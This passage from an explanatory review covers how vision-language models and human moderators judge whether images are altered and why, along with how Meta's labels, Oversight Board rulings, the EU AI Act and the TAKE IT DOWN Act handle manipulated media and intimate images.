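The separation was incomplete. One of the two models had earlier written notes on each edit with access to the instruction, and both models received those notes when they chose the labels. The polite wording was gone, but the notes could still have influenced how the models interpreted an edit.

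Each labelling model estimated how plausible every purpose was, and the researchers averaged the results. Suppose one model gave misinformation 0.6 and better appearance 0.3, while the other gave them 0.3 and 0.7. The averages would be 0.45 and 0.5, so the main label would be better appearance. The two models gave the same main purpose for 74 per cent of local and regional edits, close to the 79 per cent agreement (a kappa of 0.63) for the human reviewers described earlier. The task is therefore subjective, but people and larger models can do it fairly consistently.

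Nguyen and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on these labels. It named a purpose only when it judged a picture to be edited:

| | Familiar types of edit | New types of edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edits for which it named a purpose | 943 of 1,950 | 168 of 450 |
| Main purpose matched the label | 64.2% | 51.2% |
| Score for always guessing the commonest purpose | 58.6% | 79.2% |

On familiar types, the model matched the label for about 53 more edits than it would have by always giving the same answer. It did best on the most common purpose, improving appearance, identifying 81 per cent of those edits. For misinformation, changed identities, altered documents and commercial use, it identified between 41 and 53 per cent, and for humour only 5 per cent. It correctly judged whether an edit was harmful 76.8 per cent of the time, compared with 69.9 per cent for always answering "benign".

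These percentages leave out the 1,007 familiar edits that the model failed to flag. If those count as failures, the model both flagged the edit and named its labelled purpose for only 31 per cent of the 1,950 familiar edits.

On new types of edit, the model did much worse than always guessing the same answer. It called 35.7 per cent of the harmful edits harmful, but also 38.6 per cent of the harmless ones. A moderator who used these answers to decide what to review first would have done no better than choosing at random.

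The new types of edit, including changed fonts, were the same as in the detection tests, and Nano-Banana had again made every edit. The model's AUC for detecting edits fell only from 92.7 to 90.1 on the new types. Detection could hold up because the editor left a similar trace in every picture, but that trace is the same whether an edit is a joke or a fraud. Predicting purpose therefore failed on an easier test than the one the detectors had failed, which used a different editor.

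The robustness objection also applies to the remedy that Da and colleagues proposed. A model that predicts purpose can learn which purposes usually go with which types of edit, much as a forgery detector can learn one editor's peculiarities. In the training labels, replaced text had an average severity of 1.59 and changes to age or gender 1.66, both well above most other edits. The model may have learned to treat altered text as suspicious, even when the change was only a harmless change of font.

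This explanation is plausible but untested. A good check would be to always guess the most common purpose for each type of edit, instead of one purpose for all types. If that rule also scored about 64 per cent on familiar types, the model would have learned little about purpose beyond recognising the type of edit.

The failure on new types also comes from only 168 answers by one small model, and other models wrote the labels it had to match. This result is good evidence that the training method does not generalise, but weak evidence about what a much larger model could do.

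### Whether written reasons help

When a model explains its answer, a moderator can check the explanation. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, however, asking for the explanation first made detection much worse. The version that named an edit's type and purpose without written reasons had an AUC of 92.7, while a version that had to describe the evidence before giving its verdict scored 53.1, close to guessing. Putting the verdict first and giving it more weight in training raised the AUC to 87.2.

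The researchers also tested whether the verdict depended on the evidence the model cited. They filled in the region identified in the explanation and asked the model again. This reversed the verdict for 76.6 per cent of the edits the model had caught, compared with 36.9 per cent when they filled in a random region of the same shape. For authentic photographs the model had wrongly flagged, the figures were 67.6 and 36.6 per cent. When they gave the model an explanation written for a different picture, its verdict followed that explanation every time.

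Even when a model's explanation is the real basis for its verdict, the explanation can be false. If a model flags a photograph because of "unnatural shadows" around a car, the moderator should look at the shadows before accepting the verdict.

Explaining before giving a verdict does not always ruin detection. Udayanga and colleagues reported strong results on several image collections with the reward-trained model described earlier, which also reasons first. Nguyen and colleagues tried similar rewards, but their model's AUC rose only to 57.1. The two teams used different images and training, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Both tested explanations of whether a picture was edited, so explanations of its purpose need a separate test.

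### Misleading news and the value of a trusted article

A post usually has a caption as well as a picture. In *Seeing Through Deception*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could recognise misleading intent in a picture and caption together. They argued that earlier collections, including EMU, recorded only what viewers thought the creator intended, so they chose the intent first and then created each news item to fit it.

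The study started with 2,000 genuine news items on ten topics, each with an image, a caption and a trustworthy article. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, acted as a news creator with a chosen area of influence, such as public health, and a plan for influencing it. In one example, a false caption blamed the collapse of icebergs on secret underwater nuclear tests, and the picture of broken ice fitted that caption as well as it fitted the true one.

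The researchers made six versions of each item, 12,000 in total. Three changed the caption and three changed the image. In each group, one version was subtly misleading, one was significantly misleading and one was a faithful rewording or reconstruction. An image model produced both the faithful and the misleading images, so a model being tested couldn't answer correctly just by recognising AI generation. This avoids the weakness in the MIC caption test described earlier, where only the conflicting pictures came from an AI editor.

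Three graduate students compared a sample of the new versions with the originals and judged whether each could mislead an average reader. Their combined judgement matched the intended label for 99.2 per cent of the changed captions and 89.2 per cent of the changed images.

Wu and colleagues then tested 14 vision-language models, giving them the image, the caption and the trustworthy article. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of them when the researchers asked them to look for inconsistencies:

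| Model | Subtle caption change | Significant caption change | Subtle image change | Significant image change | Faithful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0 | 93.0 | 53.3 | 73.9 | 80.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4 | 90.2 | 50.3 | 71.1 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4o | 70.2 | 93.3 | 51.7 | 69.3 | 78.0 |
| o4-mini | 72.4 | 94.0 | 46.3 | 66.5 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.8 | 45.9 | 21.3 | 35.8 | 94.6 |
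| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The stronger models caught most significant changes but only about half of the subtle image changes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B called everything faithful, so its perfect score in the last column does not show that it can judge faithfulness.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 news posts, 100 have a subtly misleading image and the rest have faithful ones. At its measured rates, Gemini 2.5 Pro would flag about 53 of the misleading posts and 177 of the faithful ones. About 23 per cent of the flagged posts would be misleading, compared with 10 per cent of all posts. The flags would help a moderator decide what to review first, but more than three-quarters of them would be wrong.

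The models were worse at explaining what was misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the image as the misleading part in only 35.5 per cent of the cases with subtle image changes. In another task, the models had to choose up to three areas of society that the creator wanted to influence. The best average F1 scores were 75.2 out of 100 for changed captions and 55.1 for changed images.

Much of the success depended on the trustworthy article. GPT-4o caught only 21.8 per cent of the subtle caption changes without it, compared with 70.2 per cent with all its inputs. A false caption can fit its picture perfectly, so the model may have no way to detect the change without a reliable account of the event. Moderators often have no such article, especially in the first hours after an event. A platform would need to search for reliable reports, and the model's judgement would depend on the results.

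Wu and colleagues also compared a prompt that asked models to consider what an item implied with one that asked them to check whether its parts agreed with each other and with the article. Checking for agreement generally worked better. o4-mini caught 46.3 per cent of subtle image changes with the agreement prompt and 25.7 per cent with the implications prompt. Part of this gain came from flagging more items of every kind, since its score on faithful images fell from 91.6 to 78.7 per cent, but its average across the three kinds of image still rose by about 11 points. A platform might therefore do better to have a model compare a post with reliable evidence first, and leave the question of harm until afterwards.

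### Answers that change with the wording

The models' answers also depended on irrelevant features such as the caption's tone. Several models were more likely to miss a misleading caption if it sounded professional than if it was openly sensational, so a competent propagandist would choose a professional tone.

A hint in the prompt had an even larger effect. Wu and colleagues told models that an item might contain deliberate distortions or that it was reliable, while instructing them to rely on the evidence. Without a hint, GPT-4o caught 71.1 per cent of misleading items. It caught 29.3 per cent when told the item was reliable and 87.6 per cent when warned of possible distortions. But the warning also reduced its accuracy on faithful items from 82.3 to 61.1 per cent.

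A moderator's prompt on a real platform could easily begin "Users have reported this picture as fake", which may make the model more likely to call the picture fake, whatever it shows. Platforms should measure error rates with the exact prompt they intend to use, and leave out the number of reports when they want an independent assessment.

In a smaller test, all five models did worse on edited images than on fully generated ones, with 200 images of each kind. GPT-4o caught 66 per cent of the subtly misleading pictures that a newer image generator had made from scratch, but 48 per cent of those made by editing with Nano-Banana. For significant changes, the figures were 84 and 61 per cent. The main test used fully generated pictures, so its scores probably overstate how well models would do on the altered photographs that moderators see.

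After training on 6,000 examples of misleading news, Qwen2.5-VL-7B also improved on three misinformation tests drawn from other collections. Its scores out of 100 rose from 28.0 to 58.7, from 32.7 to 42.0 and from 44.9 to 68.6. This is more encouraging than the failure to predict purpose on new types of edit. However, the untrained model had called every item in the main test faithful, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to answer "misleading" more often. The three tests also required only a judgment of whether content was misinformation, which is easier than working out why someone made it.

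The main scores in *Seeing Through Deception* have a similar limit. Every misleading item came from a simulated creator who meant to mislead, and every other item was faithful, so the collection has no honest mistakes, such as an editor attaching the wrong archive photograph to a true story. A model that spotted contradictions could therefore score well even if it couldn't tell a lie from an error. Its answers are best understood as judgements about what a reader would wrongly infer, which is what a moderator usually needs to know first.

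### What stronger models could change

Larger models did much better in these tests. The Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters detected none of the subtle caption changes, while the 32-billion version detected 27.5 per cent and the 72-billion version 49.6 per cent. The strongest models that Wu and colleagues tested date from 2025. Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model, to help prepare annotations for their human reviewers, but did not measure how well it predicted purpose. The poor results of their small model therefore do not show the limit of what AI in general can do.

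Stronger models could plausibly fix several of these failures. PELICAN's worst errors came from a lack of common sense about events and people, and newer models have far more knowledge of both. They should also be better at detecting a swapped sign or a broken window if a moderator asks them to look for one. A model that can search the web could find the source image or a reliable report, and having that kind of context helped GPT-4o a great deal.

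To find out, researchers would need to test these models on new types of edit as well as new editors, and compare the results with those from always guessing the most common purpose. The test should include honest mistakes, harmless edits that look alarming, and the same altered picture posted both as a contest entry and as a supposed leak. Researchers should also report how often a model wrongly calls a harmless picture harmful, since it may catch more harmful pictures only because it flags more pictures of every kind.

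Even the strongest model could not tell from a sexual image whether the person shown had consented, so a moderator would still have to find that out from the person.

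## Acting on the judgement: labels, removal and law

After judging a picture, a moderator still has to apply a rule to it. Some rules depend on how the picture was made, for example with AI, so the moderator needs evidence about the file. Others depend on what the picture shows or does. To enforce a ban on publishing sexual images without consent, the moderator needs evidence about the person shown, and both genuine photographs and forgeries can break the ban. Many rules combine both kinds of condition, so they don't cover a harmful picture that meets only one.

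### The altered video of President Biden

In October 2022 Joe Biden went to vote with his adult granddaughter. He placed an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, at her instruction, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone later looped the footage so that he seemed to touch her chest repeatedly. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second version with a caption calling Biden a "sick pedophile". Another user reported the post, but Meta left it up.

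That user appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations. In *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), the Board's members agreed that the video did not break Meta's policy on manipulated media. The policy banned only videos made or altered with AI that showed people saying words they never said. The looped video involved no AI and showed a false action. The majority also thought the loop was obvious, though a minority believed it could mislead an average user.

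The Board called the policy "incoherent" and criticised its focus on how people made content instead of on the harm Meta wanted to prevent. Experts had told the Board that edits without AI were more common and not necessarily less misleading. The Board recommended that Meta cover every method of alteration, include audio and content showing people doing things they had not done, and state which harms it was trying to prevent, such as interference with voting. It also wanted Meta to stop removing altered media that broke no other rule and label it instead as significantly altered and possibly misleading.

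Under the proposal, evidence of a significant and potentially misleading alteration would still justify a label, but removal would require a breach of another rule, such as the one on hate speech. Meta would label every copy of the video, whatever the caption. A label saying the footage was altered would be just as accurate on a post exposing the fake.

The Board advised Meta to leave photographs out for now. If Meta labelled only a small share of altered photographs, viewers might assume that the rest were trustworthy. Meta had also presented evidence that labels become less effective over time, possibly because people see too many of them. Labelling every edited picture could cause the same problem on the platform in the earlier example, because 300,000 of its million pictures would carry a label and only 600 of those would be harmful.

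### Who applies Meta's labels

Meta agreed to add context to manipulated media instead of removing it, as it recalls in Meta's *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025), a page about a later case. It now uses three labels. In a March 2026 decision about an AI-generated war video, the Oversight Board described how Meta applies them and when it removes misinformation as physically dangerous:

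| Action | Condition | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI Info" label | Someone used AI | Software, or the person posting | Standard markers in an image file, or the poster's disclosure |
| "High Risk" label | Digital alteration, and a particularly high risk of deceiving the public about something important | Meta's in-house policy staff | Reliable signs of alteration, such as a forensic expert's conclusion, and a judgement about the risk |
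| "High Risk AI" label | The same, with AI | Meta's in-house policy staff | The same, with reliable signs of AI use |
| Removal | A likely direct contribution to imminent violence or physical harm | Meta, relying on outside partners | The partners' assessment of the danger |

Meta's "AI Info" label takes little effort to apply, but it misses files without markers and can draw attention to harmless edits, as the complaints about "Made with AI" showed. Meta can apply it automatically only to still images. For video and audio, Meta relies mainly on uploaders to disclose that they used AI, which someone trying to deceive people is unlikely to do.

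Whether a post gets one of Meta's two "High Risk" labels depends partly on what it would lead people to believe. Ordinary moderators cannot apply these labels, so a post gets one only if it reaches the policy staff. Neither label makes Meta show the post to fewer people, but anyone who tries to share it sees a notice first.

The later case, the Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, concerned a video that never reached those staff. In March 2025 the authorities arrested the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to the International Criminal Court in the Netherlands. A Facebook user then shared footage of a protest in Serbia with added chants of "Duterte", a patriotic Filipino song and the word "Netherland". The original post had about 100,000 views.

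Meta's software flagged the post as possible misinformation and sent it to the fact-checkers' queue, where posts expire after seven days, but no fact-checker reviewed it. Several similar videos already had a "False" rating, but Meta's matching software did not classify this one as nearly identical to them, partly because of the added song. In November 2025 the Board ruled that Meta was right to leave the post up but should have given it a "High Risk" label.

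A pixel-level check could have found the added word, but a moderator who recognised the Serbian flags in the crowd would have had much better evidence that the post was misleading.

Looser matching would have caught this copy, but the Board accepted that it could also put a "False" rating on a video that used the same footage to expose the deception. Judging meaning has this disadvantage because a finding that a post is misleading may not hold for a copy with a different caption or sound, whereas a finding that the footage was altered applies to every copy.

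The war video from the March 2026 decision showed ruined buildings, supposedly live from the Israeli city of Haifa during the conflict with Iran in June 2025. A Facebook page posing as a news source posted it, and it received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it a total of nine times, but nobody at Meta reviewed it until the Board took up the case. By then, Meta's staff thought it was too late for a label to be useful. The Board decided that the video needed a "High Risk AI" label but not removal, because it was unlikely to lead to violence.

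The video came down instead because of how the accounts running the page had behaved. When the Board asked about the people behind the page, Meta investigated and disabled three accounts for offences such as misrepresenting their identity and artificially boosting engagement. This removed the page and everything on it. Meta could have acted on this evidence without deciding whether the video was fake or what viewers would conclude from it.

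These cases show that a rule about meaning can miss widely viewed posts if only a small specialist team may apply it. They cannot be used to estimate how often Meta's system fails, because the Board chose them to examine its weaknesses. Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, writes in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* (2026) that Meta was still considering whether to apply the "High Risk" labels more often. Meta had declined to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content.

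### A fake removed as hate speech

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a video, apparently made with AI, in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. The councillor and another person reported it and then appealed, but nobody at Meta reviewed the post. When the Oversight Board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rules and did not need an AI label.

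In September 2026, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove an AI video that faked a UK politician's views on immigration (*AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*). The majority found that the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. That reasoning does not depend on the video being fake. If the video had not been hate speech, the majority would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label.

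The councillor therefore got the video removed because of what it said about other people. Meta's bullying rules give public figures less protection, and the Board found that those rules did not require removal. If the forged video had shown her admitting to taking a bribe, Meta would probably only have labelled it, even though it could have damaged her reputation more.

Some members thought that the video attacked the councillor's supposed views, not refugees, and that political speech deserved more protection. If the video were not hate speech, one minority would have preferred the milder "AI Info" label, while another would have removed the video because the harm was serious and Meta rarely applies labels in practice. The members disagreed about the video's meaning and the right response despite strong evidence that it was fabricated. Rules that depend on meaning will often lead to such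 disagreements, making the results harder to predict for people who post and report pictures.

On the same day, the Board ordered Meta to remove an AI-generated video mocking a young Muslim campaigner. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Board made nine recommendations across the two cases. In the councillor's case, the majority wanted heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content, and more measures to limit its spread.

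### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The definition considers both how the content was made and how it would appear to a viewer, but does not require harm.

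Article 50 of the Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output as artificial or manipulated in a machine-readable form. The watermarks and signed records described earlier can serve this purpose. "Deployers", meaning people or organisations that use an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional activity, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. For obviously satirical or artistic works, they can do this in a way that does not spoil the work.

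Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, 2026). But providers whose systems were already on the market got a few extra months to add the marks.

The marking duty exempts AI that assists with standard editing, or that does not substantially alter the user's material or its "semantics", meaning what it conveys. The law firm Stephenson Harwood summarises the exemption in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) as standard editing "that does not change substance or meaning".

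On a plain reading, the duties would apply to some familiar examples as follows:

| Example | Must the AI provider ensure a mark? | Must the user disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| A photographer uses AI to remove red-eye | No | No |
| A company uses AI to remove two vehicles from a fire-safety photograph | Yes | Yes |
| A private person uses AI to put a politician in a room full of drugs and posts the result as a leak | Yes | No |
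| A campaign darkens an opponent's face without AI | No | No |
| Someone posts a genuine photograph with a false date | No | No |

The exemption is a sensible attempt to separate trivial edits from important ones, but it would be hard for software to apply to each picture. The same instruction-based editor can remove a speck of dust or a warning sign. To mark only the picture with the missing sign, the provider's software would have to detect that the sign mattered, and small changes like this are still difficult for models. Marking every picture is easier and safer for the provider, but the mark then shows only that someone used AI.

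The disclosure duty requires more of the person using the AI, who knows what they changed. But a company that edits a photograph to deceive an inspector is unlikely to disclose the edit. The duty could still allow an authority to penalise the company afterwards for hiding its use of AI, without having to prove what the company intended.

### Laws about intimate images

Other laws target a particular harm. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are genuine or forged. For images of adults, this is a crime only if the publisher intends to cause harm or causes it, including psychological, financial or reputational harm.

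Since May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. That person can say whether they consented, which neither forgery detectors nor vision-language models can determine. A platform does not need to establish how someone made the image before removing it.

Authenticity does matter in the Act's criminal provisions on forgeries, which cover only images that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones. These provisions might therefore not cover a crude or cartoonish picture, even though an openly fake image can humiliate the person shown.

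Relying on requests creates different errors. Victims who never discover an image cannot ask for its removal, and someone could make a false request to suppress a lawful picture. The Act does not require platforms to hear from the person who posted the image, and it protects them from liability if they remove a lawful picture in good faith. With only 48 hours to decide, a cautious platform has good reason to remove images it is unsure about. Such removals are easier to defend for sexual images, where a delay can do lasting damage, than for pictures that someone merely calls misleading.

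The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. It can prevent an image from being made, whereas a removal request comes only after publication. But the ban does not cover similar forgeries made by hand, so it works best alongside rules that apply to the images themselves.

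### What labels and explanations do to viewers

An "AI" label indicates how an image or video was made, not whether it is misleading. Such a label on the Duterte video could have been wrong, since adding a song and some text does not require AI. On a harmless picture retouched with AI, the label would be accurate, but viewers might take it to mean that the picture was false. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, described earlier, a mistaken deepfake warning made people less likely to rely on a genuine video, and correct warnings removed only about half of a fake confession's influence.

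*Explaining Why Fake Photos are Fake* (Ruffin, Wang and Levchenko, 2023) tested whether giving viewers more information about an alteration helps, using 543 people in the United States. The altered photographs had circulated online, mostly in political disinformation. One group saw the originals and another saw the altered versions. A third saw the altered versions with the changed area highlighted, a short explanation, and the matching part of the original.

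Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with the message that the researchers thought each fake was meant to convey, such as "Joe Biden inappropriately touches women". They also rated their feelings about the person or people shown. The table gives the differences in points, after adjusting for prior opinion and gender. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference:

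| Altered photograph | Agreement: fake compared with original | Agreement: explained fake compared with fake alone | Feelings: explained fake compared with fake alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic lawmakers with swastikas on their clothes | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.27* |
| Donald Trump with a bloated face | +0.04 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Joe Biden with his hands on a reporter's breasts | +0.20 | −0.57* | −0.53* |
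| Actor Jim Varney with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein | +0.44* | −0.58* | −0.40* |
| Model Kendall Jenner with a Black Lives Matter sign | +0.50* | −0.15 | −0.21 |
| A gun-control activist tearing up the US Constitution | +0.62* | −0.44* | +0.01 |
| A man attacking a police officer, with an Antifa logo on his jacket | +0.19 | −0.25 | +0.13 |

The fakes clearly changed agreement in three of the seven cases. The explanation cancelled the effect of the Varney picture and about 70 per cent of the effect of the Constitution picture, but made little difference for Jenner. It also made people less likely to believe the accusation against Biden, although the fake had not clearly made them more likely to. People may have trusted the accusation less after learning that someone had forged evidence for it.

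In three cases, the explanation made participants feel worse about the people shown. Ruffin and colleagues suggest that continued exposure to the fake may be why, but the comparison group saw the fake too. The highlighting may have drawn attention to the most damaging part of the picture. An explanation can therefore correct a belief while adding to the harm. The researchers suggest showing the original instead, with a note that an altered version has circulated.

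Each version of a picture had only about 90 viewers, so the experiment could have missed small effects. No group saw a short label without an explanation, so the experiment also cannot show which of the two works better.

### Teaching people to spot edits

Platforms could also try to make viewers better at recognising altered pictures. In a separate survey of 113 people, Ruffin and colleagues found that participants identified pictures correctly 60 per cent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Participants also called 150 of 339 genuine pictures manipulated.

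Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media*, tested two kinds of training on 268 people. Each person judged 16 genuine and 16 altered pictures. One group received no help, another was told after each answer whether the answer was right, and a third also received short lessons on editing techniques. The groups averaged 18.0, 22.1 and 22.3 correct answers out of 32. Feedback raised accuracy from 56 to 69 per cent, and adding the lessons made almost no further difference.

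The improvement appeared within the first four pictures, so feedback is a quick form of training. But Hoq and colleagues did not test whether the improvement lasted or carried over to pictures from other sources. All the pictures came from r/photoshopbattles, the contest forum that Da and colleagues used, so participants may have learned what that forum's edits tend to look like. Pictures with something erased remained the hardest to judge, and such edits can hide a hazard.

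Training of this kind teaches people to judge whether an image was altered, as a forgery detector does, so even someone who did this perfectly would accept an unaltered image presented out of context. Looking for alterations also takes time. People in the survey by Ruffin and colleagues spent about 27 seconds on each picture, while Facebook users spend an average of 1.7 seconds on an item in their mobile feed.

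### Neutrality and censorship

The best argument for rules about how a picture was made is that they require fewer political judgements. The Oversight Board criticised Meta's policy but accepted that judging how a message was made carries less risk of bias against particular viewpoints than judging whether its claims are true. Software can also read a watermark on millions of pictures, whereas judging what a picture means may require a person who knows the language and the events.

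The White House called its altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong a meme. A moderator who removed it as misleading would be overruling the government, whose supporters could reasonably ask whether the platform treated its opponents' memes the same way. A label saying that someone had altered her face would be easier to defend, because anyone could check it against the original. Officials with the power to remove "misleading" pictures could also use that power against their critics.

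Rules about alteration are not completely neutral, however, because someone still chooses which pictures to check and which edits are significant enough to label. Labelling every edit would avoid having to decide which edits are significant, but so many harmless pictures would then carry the label that viewers would learn little from it. Rules about alteration also favour people who deceive by other means, such as false captions.

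The censorship objection is much stronger against removal than against labels. The Board holds that preventing people from being misled is not in itself a legitimate reason to restrict expression, and that removing posts can feed accusations of bias and cover-up. A label leaves the picture available and lets viewers dispute the platform's judgement. But it does little for someone whose reputation suffers even among viewers who know the picture is fake. A minority of the Board made a similar point about the Biden video. They considered false evidence of a serious crime defamatory and did not think anything milder than removal would prevent the harm.

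Stronger action should require stronger evidence. Proof of a significant alteration can justify a factual label. Removal should require evidence of a specific harm, such as publishing a sexual image without consent, and whoever posted the image should be able to appeal. The same standard should apply to unaltered images that do the same harm.

When the source image is available, a platform can also state on the label exactly what changed. Viewers would learn more about the arrest photograph from "The original photograph does not show her crying" than from "altered" or "made with AI", and the platform would not have to say why the White House posted it.
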